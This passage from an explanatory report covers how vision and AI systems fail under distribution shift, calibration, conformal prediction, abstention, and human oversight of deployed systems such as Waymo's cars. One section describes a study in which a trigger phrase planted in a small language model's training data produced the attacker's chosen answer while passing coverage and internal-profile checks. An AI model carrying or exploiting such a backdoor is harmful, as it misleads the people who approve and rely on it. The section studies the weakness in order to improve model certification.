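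Yang and colleagues warn that leaving out those predictions also changes the mix of patients, so the difference does not measure how much the program depended on the doctors' actions. A similar restriction lowered the AUROCs of an updated version only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Yang and colleagues recommend testing a medical program at the stage of care where people will use it, with only the information available then.

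### Whether more training data removes the problem

People often argue that larger and more varied training sets will remove shortcuts, because few coincidental patterns hold in every setting. Scale does help. The large pre-trained classifier that D'Amour and colleagues tested was about twice as accurate on ObjectNet as an ordinary ResNet-50.

A million more photographs of cows on grass would not teach a network to ignore the grass. It needs images in which cows and grass appear separately. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) shows how much such examples matter, using Waterbirds, a collection in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. A network trained in the usual way classified only 57.3% of images correctly in the group where it did worst. When Kumar altered each training image slightly, the network's answer changed much more often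 for exceptions, such as a water bird on land, because it had memorised those images one by one. Giving these images more influence in training raised accuracy for the worst group to 80.8%, without any new photographs.

Varied training data alone may not be enough either. The 1,800 chest X-ray networks were trained on four collections from different institutions, but the more accurate ones still tended to do worse on most of the X-rays in the fifth.

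The reply is harder to test on models trained on billions of images from the web, because outsiders seldom know which images those were. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that standard tests of distribution shift were too easy for CLIP, a widely used model trained on images with captions, possibly because its training data included the test images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models on the groups of images that had reversed the trend for ordinary networks, and found positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00. They caution that this is not evidence of robustness, because the models may have trained on both the old and the new images, or on neither.

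*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia and MaungMaung, 2026) tested CLIP and several related models on unaltered photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers, and on pictures with misleading words written on them. CLIP's accuracy fell considerably on some of these sets, and versions of CLIP trained to resist adversarial examples could be even more vulnerable. The study did not test the strongest commercial models of 2026, which may do better, but its results contradict the claim that web-scale training by itself removes the problem.

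### Stress tests, simulation and rare cases

Engineers can also search for failures with a stress test, in which they change the images in a known way and measure how far accuracy falls. CIFAR-10-C, for example, applies 19 kinds of damage, such as fog and noise, to ordinary test photographs. Success on artificial damage does not guarantee success on natural shifts. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that methods that excelled on synthetic tasks still left large gaps on WILDS, a set of ten real-world datasets.

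Image generators allow more specific tests, because researchers can change one thing in an image and see how a network's output responds. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that does this with real chest X-rays while preserving the patient's anatomy. The results indicated that leading diagnostic networks may use shortcuts. Training on both the real and edited X-rays reduced the use of shortcuts and improved the diagnosis of every condition tested, including on two collections from outside the training data.

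Simulation can make rare events frequent, which reduces the amount of testing the rule of three requires. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once every million miles. To show on the road with 95% confidence that a car hits such a child less than once per billion miles, a company would need to drive three billion miles without hitting one. In a simulator, it could stage the scene 3,000 times with different speeds, clothing and light. If the car never hit the child, the failure rate for this scene would be below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, which corresponds to less than one collision per billion miles.

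This calculation needs a good estimate of how often the scene occurs on real roads, and simulated scenes that resemble the real ones in appearance and variety. Any difference between simulated and real images is a distribution shift. The result also covers only children who run out from behind vans. More simulated runs will not add scenes the engineers did not think of, such as a child on a skateboard holding on to the back of a bus.

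Engineers can also report accuracy separately for slices of the test set, such as night scenes or patients without drains. Someone has to label which images belong to each slice, and rare slices contain few images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that scores which gave rare slices the same weight as common ones were much too optimistic when researchers used them to choose between networks. If a slice has only two images, a network can get both right by luck and be chosen as a result.

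Programs can help find slices that nobody has listed, but they can miss some too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which presents a set of misleading cues for vision-language models, acknowledges that using only GPT-4o to find the first candidates may limit the kinds of cue in the set. The search by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues needs no description of a slice in advance, but it needs labels for the new images and hundreds or thousands of trained networks. When they asked other models to describe what the selected images had in common, the answers were inconsistent. Some cues may be impossible for a person to describe. For example, networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, but researchers have not yet been able to identify which features the networks use.

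## How to tell whether a single output can be trusted

A doctor with one X-ray wants to know whether the network is right about that patient. An average test score cannot show this, and the doctor has no correct label to compare the output with. The easiest warning sign to obtain that the output may be wrong is low confidence, because a classifier produces a confidence score with every answer.

### Confidence and calibration

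Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox become 84%, 11% and 4%. If every score were twice as large, the same image would get 98%, 2% and 0.2%. Doubling the scores never changes which category comes first, so the network would be right just as often. At most one of the two confidence levels can match how often the network is right, and the formula doesn't ensure that either does.

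Training encourages a network's confidence to match its accuracy, because the loss function penalises confident errors. But once the network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, larger scores lower the loss further without making the network more accurate on new images.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a weather service that forecasts a 70% to 80% chance of rain on 50 days in a year. The forecasts are well calibrated if it rains on 38 of those days (76%), but not if it rains on only 20.

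The usual measure of a classifier's calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, we sort images into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a network labels 1,000 images. On 600 of them, its average confidence is 95% and its accuracy is 90%. On the other 400, its average confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 60%. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

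This network is right on 78% of the images overall. If it reported 78% confidence every time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help a user identify the 220 wrong answers. Calibration concerns averages, and a user also needs confidence to be lower on the wrong answers than on the right ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in a study of networks that classify satellite images.

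### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to improve calibration is to divide every score by the same number, T, before applying softmax. A T above 1 lowers the network's confidence and a T below 1 raises it. Engineers choose the T that works best on labelled images kept out of training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that this cannot reduce accuracy, because the categories stay in the same order.

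Early studies found that deep networks were usually overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image classifiers were right more often than their confidence implied. One of these, ConvNeXt, had 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet and a calibration error of 9.4 points. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 1.6 points.

Temperature scaling can worsen calibration when images differ from those used to set it. Hekler and colleagues also tested artificially damaged photographs at five levels of severity. For EVA, another recent classifier, temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 1.8 points at the fourth level and 3.4 at the fifth. The newer networks were originally underconfident, and damage partly offset this because it lowers accuracy more than confidence. Temperature scaling raised their confidence to suit clean images, which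 removed the underconfidence that had helped offset the effect of damage.

Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 networks on satellite images with artificial cloud, using 400 clear images to choose the temperature, T. At the third of five levels of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Networks pre-trained on satellite images had a calibration error of 40.0 points without temperature scaling and 40.3 with it. Because T was chosen on clear images, it could not account for the effect of cloud. Li and colleagues instead adjust the temperature of a general-purpose model during use, without labels, so that its confidence matches that of the specialised network they are testing.

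Even with an ideal T, temperature scaling redistributes probability but cannot create a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, according to *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026).

### Disagreement between networks

Disagreement within an ensemble can signal that an output is unreliable. Suppose two of three separately trained networks give a photograph a 90% probability of being a cat, and the third gives it 10%. The average is about 63%, so the ensemble is less confident than the individual networks, each of which is very sure of its own answer. Networks tend to disagree more on unfamiliar kinds of image, as the ResNet-50 copies did when they were tested on ObjectNet instead of ImageNet.

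In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles stayed calibrated under distribution shift much better than temperature scaling did. The satellite results are less encouraging, since ensembles of five helped somewhat at the third level of cloud but left large errors. For one network, Prithvi, the ensemble lowered the calibration error by 2.6 points at that level but raised it by 2.7 points at the fifth.

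These ensembles were a weak version of the method. Their members shared every layer except the last, so they all used the same representation of the image, and only the last layer could make their outputs differ. Five networks trained separately from the start might have done better.

Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that considers a range of possible functions instead of a single one. This roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 3.6 to 10.8 points.

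### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier trained to label images as cats, dogs or foxes must divide 100% of its probability among those three categories, even if the picture shows a lung. A separate detector can flag such an input. One common design stores the network's representations of its training images and measures the distance from a new image's representation to the nearest stored ones. Another measures the distance to the average representation of each category, allowing for how widely that category spreads in each direction. Engineers then set a distance limit that, for example, only 5% of familiar images exceed.

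Lehmann and colleagues measured the quantity that such detectors rely on, though they did not test the detectors themselves. They compared representations of clean and damaged images on a scale where 1 means that the images kept their arrangement relative to one another. Networks pre-trained on satellite images scored about 0.82 and those pre-trained on ordinary photographs about 0.61, though both kinds lost similar amounts of accuracy. In the satellite group, about 14% of damaged images had moved further than the median and were labelled wrongly with confidence still above 90%, compared with 6% in the other group. A detector based on distance might have caught some of these errors, but it has less to measure when a representation hardly moves as the image deteriorates.

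*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) uses a different detector. If it can tell new inputs from old ones, the inputs have changed. The researchers applied it to videos of people speaking, with one model predicting the speaker's sentiment from the words and another from the sound and picture. When they corrupted the words, the first model failed but its confidence stayed high. Giving more weight to the more confident model led to an error rate of 51.1%, the same as simple averaging. Weighting the models based largely on how far each model's inputs had shifted reduced the error rate to 43.1%, the same as using only sound and picture.

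A network can correctly label a blurred photograph that is very different from its training images. It can also mislabel an ordinary photograph, so an unfamiliar input does not always mean a wrong label.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. For a classifier with an error allowance of 10%, the set will contain the right class at least 90% of the time.

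1. Collect 999 labelled images that the network did not train on. These are the calibration images.
2. Give each image a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to its true label. A high score means that the network did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new image, calculate the same score for every possible label, and put each label whose score does not exceed the threshold into the set.

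If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. A photograph given 70% for cat, 20% for dog and 6% for fox gets the set {cat, dog}, and one given 97% for cat gets {cat}.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. The new image's true label also has a score, although it is unknown. If the new image is of the same kind as the other 999, this score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The set includes the true label whenever this score is in one of the first 900 places, so the chance of including it is 900/1,000, or 90%, and ties can only raise that chance.

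The guarantee does not depend on the network's accuracy or calibration, but a poor network produces larger, less useful sets. Bellotti and Zhao point out that demanding 100% certainty would produce a set containing every label.

The counting argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 1,000 images is equally probable. Independent images from the same source satisfy this condition. If the source changes, the guarantee no longer holds. Shakhovska and colleagues calibrated a text classifier on Telegram messages from January 2026, aiming for sets that contained the right label 90% of the time. The sets did so 93% of the time in January but only 82% by May, as the war news in the messages changed.

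Like the test guarantees, this guarantee holds on average. If 90% of scans are easy and their sets contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time, the sets for the other 10% could contain it only 45% of the time, because 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90. The guaranteed 90% is also an average over possible collections of calibration images. With a single collection of 999, the rate will usually be within two percentage points of 90%.

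Neighbouring video frames break the assumption. Suppose an engineer takes 999 consecutive frames, about 33 seconds of video, from a drive in daylight, and the car then enters a tunnel. The next frame resembles the one just before it more than it resembles the first, so the order matters. These frames also count for much less than 999 separate examples, as they would in an ordinary test. Choosing one random frame from each of 999 independent drives restores the guarantee for a random frame from another such drive, but not for every stretch of that drive.

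### Adjusting the sets over time

In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published a version for sequences, called adaptive conformal inference, that does not need exchangeability. It changes the error allowance after every prediction:

next allowance = current allowance + γ × (target error rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last set left out the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small constant. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the allowance from 0.100 to 0.091. The threshold then moves from the 900th to the 909th smallest score, which makes the next set larger. If the set instead includes the true label, the allowance rises from 0.100 to 0.101 and the threshold moves to the 899th score. If the allowance falls to zero or below, the set includes every label.

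The rule guarantees that after N predictions, the share of misses differs from 10% by at most 0.91/(0.01 × N). After 1,000 frames this limit is 9.1 percentage points, which is almost no guarantee. After 10,000 frames, or about five and a half minutes of video, it is 0.9 points. The guarantee holds for any sequence, even one chosen by an opponent to cause errors.

The sets can be useless even when the long-run share of misses is right. A method that included every label in nine sets out of ten and no labels in the tenth would also miss exactly 10% of the time. Misses can also cluster: starting from an allowance of 0.1, the rule can miss 12 times in a row before the set includes every label. The rule also needs the true answer after each prediction. A weather service gets tomorrow's temperature a day later, but a car usually gets no label for an object it has passed.

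### Abstention

A system can abstain, which means it gives no answer and passes the case to a person or a fallback system. It might abstain when its confidence is low, when the models in an ensemble give different answers, when a conformal prediction set contains several labels, or when the answer changes between slightly shifted copies of the image. For each of these criteria, engineers have to decide how many correct answers they will give up to avoid one error.

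*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) measured this trade-off by testing Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, and the system accepted only answers with confidence above a threshold.

| Confidence threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Questions passed on |
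|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 296 | 70 | 23.6% | 4 |
| 0.71 | 191 | 18 | 9.4% | 109 |
| 0.92 | 52 | 1 | 1.9% | 248 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.71 leaves another 105 questions unanswered. The model had answered 52 of these incorrectly and 53 correctly, so the system loses about one correct answer for each error it avoids. Raising the threshold again to 0.92 avoids 17 more errors but loses 122 more correct answers, or about seven for each error.

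The best confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm an error does compared with passing the case to a person. If an error does 20 times as much harm, the system should answer only when the chance of error is below 1 in 20. This rule requires the system's confidence to be calibrated. It also assumes that the people who receive the difficult cases have time to handle them properly.

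Ortiz then gave the model six frames per video instead of 15 to 18. Average confidence fell only from 0.83 to 0.80, which Ortiz takes as a sign that the model does not recognise when it lacks evidence. But confidence should follow accuracy, not the number of frames, and the overall error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%. The 0.71 threshold still kept the error rate at about 9%, though the share of questions answered fell from 63.7% to 53.7%.

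A second test supports Ortiz's conclusion better. Confidence in this test came from the probabilities the model assigned to the five answer letters. When the model received frames from only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but average confidence fell only from 87.1% to 86.1%.

Abstention helped less on the cloudy satellite images. Lehmann and colleagues withheld the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence, and the gain in accuracy disappeared as the cloud increased. Part of this decline was unavoidable. At the highest level of cloud the networks were right only 15% of the time, so withholding a tenth of the answers could have raised accuracy to 16.7% at most. But confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The shortfall between ranking answers by confidence and ranking them perfectly, with every right answer ahead of every wrong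 one, grew from 0.038 on clear images to 0.187 at the third level of cloud.

### Predicting success before the network runs

Confidence is available only after the network has run. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have a research programme, Predictable AI, that aims to predict success beforehand. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary driving systems that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One has trouble mainly on winding roads, so a passenger can decide from a map whether to use it. Another fails in no obvious pattern. The passenger is better off with the system that has trouble on winding roads, because its failures are easier to predict.

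The programme predicts whether an output will be good, which is often easier than predicting the output itself. The Brier score, one of the measures used to judge these predictions, is the average of (p − v)², where p is the predicted chance of success and v is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A perfect predictor scores 0, and one that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. A system's unpredictability is the lowest score that any predictor of a given type and budget can reach. A system that always fails is perfectly predictable by this definition, so predictability is valuable only if the system also performs well.

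An assessor is a separate model that learns from past test results to predict whether a system will succeed at a task. Each training example describes a task and records whether the system succeeded. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports a test of this approach on AI agents that navigate a simulated environment to find rewards.

| What the prediction uses | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The most common outcome | 0.453 |
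| The average success rate of all agents | 0.248 |
| The average success rate of the agent in question | 0.176 |
| The agent, plus the reward's size, distance and position | 0.154 |
| The agent, plus all recorded features of the task | 0.148 |

Most of the improvement came from knowing the agent's average, and adding details of the task reduced the score by only another 0.028. The task developers also knew the reward's exact distance and position, but for a photograph taken on the street, someone would first have to work out which features make it hard.

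The programme's other main example used only text. Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor to predict when versions of GPT-3 would reformat data correctly. For the largest version, the assessor's Brier score was 0.125, slightly worse than the 0.096 for the model's own confidence, but the assessor could reject a task without running the model. Rejecting the tasks with less than a 1% predicted chance of success avoided 46% of failures and lost only 1.5% of correct answers. The share of correct results rose from 55.2% across all tasks to 69.2% across those that remained.

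*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard test for such assessors, with results from 41 language models on up to 11,383 exam-style questions. An assessor may use the question and the model's internal activity while processing it, but not the answer. It trains on some of the questions and makes predictions about others, including a separate collection of 5,761 reasoning problems. The main measure is the share of questions that a system can accept while keeping errors below a limit such as 5%. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that the framework could also apply to vision systems, but their data consist of text questions.

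People can't easily replace assessors. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a test in which people were only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's successes.

### Forecasting from a single run

A related method lets the model run once and then predicts what it would do in other runs. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (June 2026), Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland studied language models that write out their reasoning and are deliberately random, so the same question can get different answers. They ran a model ten times on each question and recorded how often each answer recurred. They then trained a copy of the model to read one run, including the reasoning, and predict how likely another run was to give the same answer. They trained a second copy to predict how much the answer depended on each part of the question.

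For Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, the forecaster's predicted chances of repetition had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the measured ones, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same runs, but their predictions had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.27 and took an estimated more than 10,000 times as much computation. For dependence on parts of the question, the correlation was 0.65 for the forecaster, 0.42 for GPT-5.4 and 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.6.

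The forecasters did not transfer well to new kinds of question. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters for another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on two collections of questions and tested them on a third. The correlations for repetition were between 0.01 and 0.24, though further training on the third collection raised them to between 0.19 and 0.54.

All these tests used text. A model can also give the same wrong answer ten times, so consistent answers are not necessarily correct. An ordinary image classifier gives the same label every time it is run on the same image, so rerunning it adds no information. The forecaster that predicts how an output depends on parts of the input may be more useful for images, because it could in principle reveal that a diagnosis depends on a chest drain.

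Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, predict the quality of an output after the model has produced it. Their method uses signs such as how closely several answers to the same request agree, and as few as 16 scored examples were enough to train it. They tested it only on text and code.

### Models with identical test results

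Accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage all depend on how a model behaves on test data. In August 2026, Shakhovska and colleagues published a theorem showing that two models can match on every such measure and still behave very differently in use.

Suppose model A computes 2x₁ and model B computes 2x₁ + 8x₂, and both answer "yes" when the result is above zero. The input x₂ comes from a sensor that reads zero in every test case, so the two models give the same outputs throughout the test. Once the models are in use, the sensor starts to read 1. For x₁ = −1, model A then computes −2 and answers "no", while model B computes 6 and answers "yes".

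Shakhovska and colleagues prove that two models can have identical test results and later differ in accuracy by any chosen gap below 50 percentage points. Their numerical example used a weight of 8 on an input that was always zero during testing, so the two models' test results were identical. When the input became active, one model was 82% accurate and the other 41%. The proof follows the same pattern, which is also how underspecification arises.

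Real test data rarely contain an input that never varies, so a second theorem covers inputs that vary slightly. The smaller the variation, the smaller the difference between the two networks' test results, but the difference in use remains. The theorems prove that such pairs of networks exist, not that they are common. An attacker can create such a pair by training a network to respond to a rare trigger that no test image contains.

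Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that approving a model before use requires access to its internals as well as its predictions. They propose measuring how strongly the output responds to each input and comparing this profile with a trusted reference. The profiles for models A and B are (2, 0) and (2, 8), which differ clearly in the response to the second input.

But the theorem assumes that testers use only data from the test distribution. A tester who can choose other inputs can set x₂ to 1 and see the two models disagree, without reading the weights. With images, it is hard to know which inputs to try, because a trigger could be any small pattern anywhere in the image. The theorem also doesn't cover detectors that run while the model is in use. In the example, a simple alarm for any nonzero value in a reading that had always been zero would have caught the trigger.

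Inspecting the internals can also fail to expose the problem. Suppose model B computes 2x₁ + 16 × ReLU(x₂ − 0.5) instead. It gives the same answers as before when x₂ is 0 or 1. At x₂ = 0 the ReLU is off, so a slight change in x₂ has no effect, and the response profile on test data is (2, 0), the same as for model A. The weight of 16 is visible in a formula this small, but it would be hard to notice among 25 million others.

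Shakhovska and colleagues report a failure of this kind. They planted a trigger phrase in the training data of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. When 20% of the examples in one category contained the phrase, adding it to other messages produced the attacker's chosen answer 99% of the time. Conformal coverage on clean messages stayed between 88% and 90%, so it did not reveal the trigger, and neither did the check of the model's internals on clean messages.

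The check did better on a simpler text classifier, where the distance from the reference profile grew from 0.10 to 0.18 as the attack became stronger. But the paper's limit for approval is 0.20, so even the strongest attack, which succeeded 88% of the time, would have passed.

The method also needs a reference profile that someone has reason to trust. For a pedestrian detector, nobody can write down how strongly the output should respond to each of 150,528 input numbers. The weights determine how the network will respond to every possible trigger, but working out those responses is a reachability problem, which may take too long to solve for a large network.

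## How deployed systems are overseen

Nobody can list all of a network's wrong outputs before it goes into use. Companies that run networks on roads and in hospitals therefore add layers of protection, so that a wrong output does less harm or someone corrects it in time. Each layer deals with a different part of the problem.

| Layer | What it protects against | Example for a driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
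| Restricted operating domain | Conditions unlike those in the tests | The company keeps its cars off roads that may flood |
| Independent sensors | A wrong output based on one sensor's data | A laser scanner detects a person whom the camera network missed |
| Run-time monitor with a simpler fallback | Any output that breaks a rule engineers can write down | A small program brakes when the gap ahead is too short |
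| Human review | Single outputs that the system marks as doubtful | A remote worker answers a question about the scene |
| Incident reporting | Failures too rare to appear in tests | The company reports every crash to a regulator |
| Recall | A fault shared by every car with the same software | The company replaces the software in the whole fleet |

### Limiting where a system runs

An operating domain is the set of conditions, such as places, weather and speeds, in which a system is approved to run. A narrow domain keeps the images the system processes in use closer to the ones it was tested on, so the test results are a better guide to how it will perform.

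Mauricio Peña (2026), chief safety officer of the driverless taxi company Waymo, described its review process in *Written Testimony* to the US Senate. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, applies 12 kinds of evaluation, including simulation and driving on closed courses. A board of three executives then approves the software for a particular domain and number of miles. No software update or new service area goes ahead without this review.

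A company can also quickly restrict the conditions in which its system operates when something goes wrong. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but kept going. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 of its driverless cars away from fast roads when flood risk was high, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. The software had detected the water, so better image recognition alone would not have prevented the incident.

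Restricting a system to a set domain fails when conditions inside that domain change without the operator knowing. In November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls, one because its cars may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and one over a fault at junctions where a person directs traffic. The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents that relies on press reports for this case, records that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo from the state's freeways days earlier. The department said three Waymo cars had driven into closed construction zones and a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and was still developing a remedy for it. One report said Waymo had already installed an update for the other fault.

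A freeway approved for self-driving cars may have workers in one of its lanes the next day. Regulators can keep the cars off freeways, but police officers may direct traffic anywhere in a city. The system has to interpret their gestures, which unfold over many video frames and can overrule the traffic lights.

### Independent sensors and simple fallbacks

Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Suppose a camera network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a lidar system also misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same person only once in a million cases. But suppose that in one case in 10,000, something makes both miss the person, such as a parked van blocking the view. The pair then fails about once in 10,000 cases, 100 times as often as if the misses were independent, and improving either sensor hardly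 helps.

A second sensor can check what the cameras report only if it measures the relevant property. Lidar can detect the shape of a school bus, but it can't tell whether a lamp is lit red, so the cameras have no such check on the colour of a light.

A run-time monitor is a program that checks a system's planned actions against a fixed rule while the system is running. If an action breaks the rule, a simpler program takes over. For example, a car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres a second. If its brakes respond after half a second and then slow it by 6 metres per second every second, it needs about 23 metres to stop (13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 6)). The monitor can brake whenever the nearest object ahead is closer than that, however the network has classified the object. This works without anyone having to predict the network's outputs. Because the monitor uses only a few numbers, engineers can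 also prove things about it that they can't prove about an image classifier.

The monitor still depends on its inputs. If the lidar doesn't detect an object, the monitor doesn't brake. If the lidar registers spray from a lorry as a solid object, the monitor brakes unnecessarily, perhaps with another car close behind. Many rules also depend on things that only a network can recognise. "Stay still while the bus's red lights are flashing" is easy to write down, but a monitor that enforces it has to detect whether the lights are flashing, so it may repeat the network's mistake.

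Waymo's cars normally pull over or stop when they cannot continue safely. This fallback works well for one car on a quiet street, but it can cause trouble when many cars stop at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of them stood at dark traffic lights, waiting for remote workers who had more requests than they could answer promptly. Peña told a senator who asked about the power cut that Waymo was updating its software and procedures, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*.

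### How well people supervise

Abstention works only if the system refers the right cases to a person who judges them well. Suppose a car misreads the signals of 10 school buses in 1,000 and requests help with six of those 10. If remote workers correct 90% of the cases they receive, an average of 4.6 errors remain, including the four that never reached a person. Those four would remain even if the workers made no mistakes.

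Waymo described how it oversees its cars in a February 2026 letter, which Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) published. About 70 remote workers, roughly half in the United States and half in the Philippines, are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars. They do not watch the cars continuously or drive them. When a situation is ambiguous, the car sends a query to a worker, who answers within seconds and is then available to help other cars. The software can reject the advice, and in most cases it resolves the ambiguity before any answer arrives.

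Waymo argues that answering its cars' requests for help is safer than driving them remotely, because the car stays in control and a delay in the connection matters less. An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it follows industry best practice. But Waymo's letter to the senator does not give figures for how often its cars request help or how often the answers are wrong.

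Medical studies give a better idea of how well people catch a system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays with suggested gradings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The results show that expert reviewers often accept wrong answers they would be expected to catch, but not how often such errors occur in a clinic, because the researchers included the wrong suggestions deliberately.

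Relying on a network may also weaken the skill that a reviewer needs. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started to use a program that marks possible growths in live video of the bowel. It compared only examinations done without the program. Before the program was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards they did so in 22.4% of 648. The study was not a randomised trial, and other changes at the clinics, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall. If the program did cause it, a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the program's errors should expect them to get worse at catching those errors over time.

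### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended, because children may be crossing. This is harder for a machine than stopping at an ordinary stop sign. A single frame can show a flashing lamp while it is dark, so the system has to combine several frames. The sign on the arm also moves, and it doesn't apply when the arm is folded against the bus.

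On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its whole left side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October, based on only one media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged that similar incidents had very probably happened before.

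The way NHTSA learned of the case shows a gap in incident reporting. A federal order requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). The order does not require a report when a car illegally passes a bus without crashing, so the regulator has to learn of such cases from news reports and cameras on buses.

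Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars on 10 December 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, explains the fault. The cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. New software dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. The feature had caused no known problem of this kind before the new software.

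By this account, the cars may have recognised the bus and its lights, but an update to one part of the system changed the effect of a feature that engineers had left alone. Retraining a neural network can similarly change answers that used to be right. Waymo does not state in its filing whether the prediction software was a neural network, although such software usually is.

The fault was also rare per mile driven. Waymo linked it to 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. A 100,000-mile trial of the new software would have had a better than 90% chance of producing no citations. A simulator could have revealed the fault, but only if engineers had suspected that a change in prediction could affect how the cars behave around school buses.

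Waymo decided on a quick correction on 30 October and installed it between 5 and 17 November. The new rule prioritizes staying still for a bus with flashing lights over moving out of its way. The company had corrected every car before it filed the recall, and no owner had to visit a garage. This speed is an advantage of recalling software, but showing that an update works is harder than installing it.

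### What happened in Austin

Most of the known cases of Waymo's driverless cars illegally passing school buses come from Austin, Texas, partly because the school district there can detect them. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. In Atlanta, officials recorded six violations, but reports there depend on someone seeing the violation happen, according to the safety engineer Philip Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

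On 20 November the district told Waymo that five violations had occurred since 5 November, when the company said its updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the updates failed, because Waymo was still installing them until 17 November. The district asked the company to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee its cars would obey the law. Topka, who heads defect investigations at NHTSA, wrote to ask whether Waymo had complied. Waymo refused the district's request, and when it announced the recall, it said it believed its recent updates were sufficient, as reported in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

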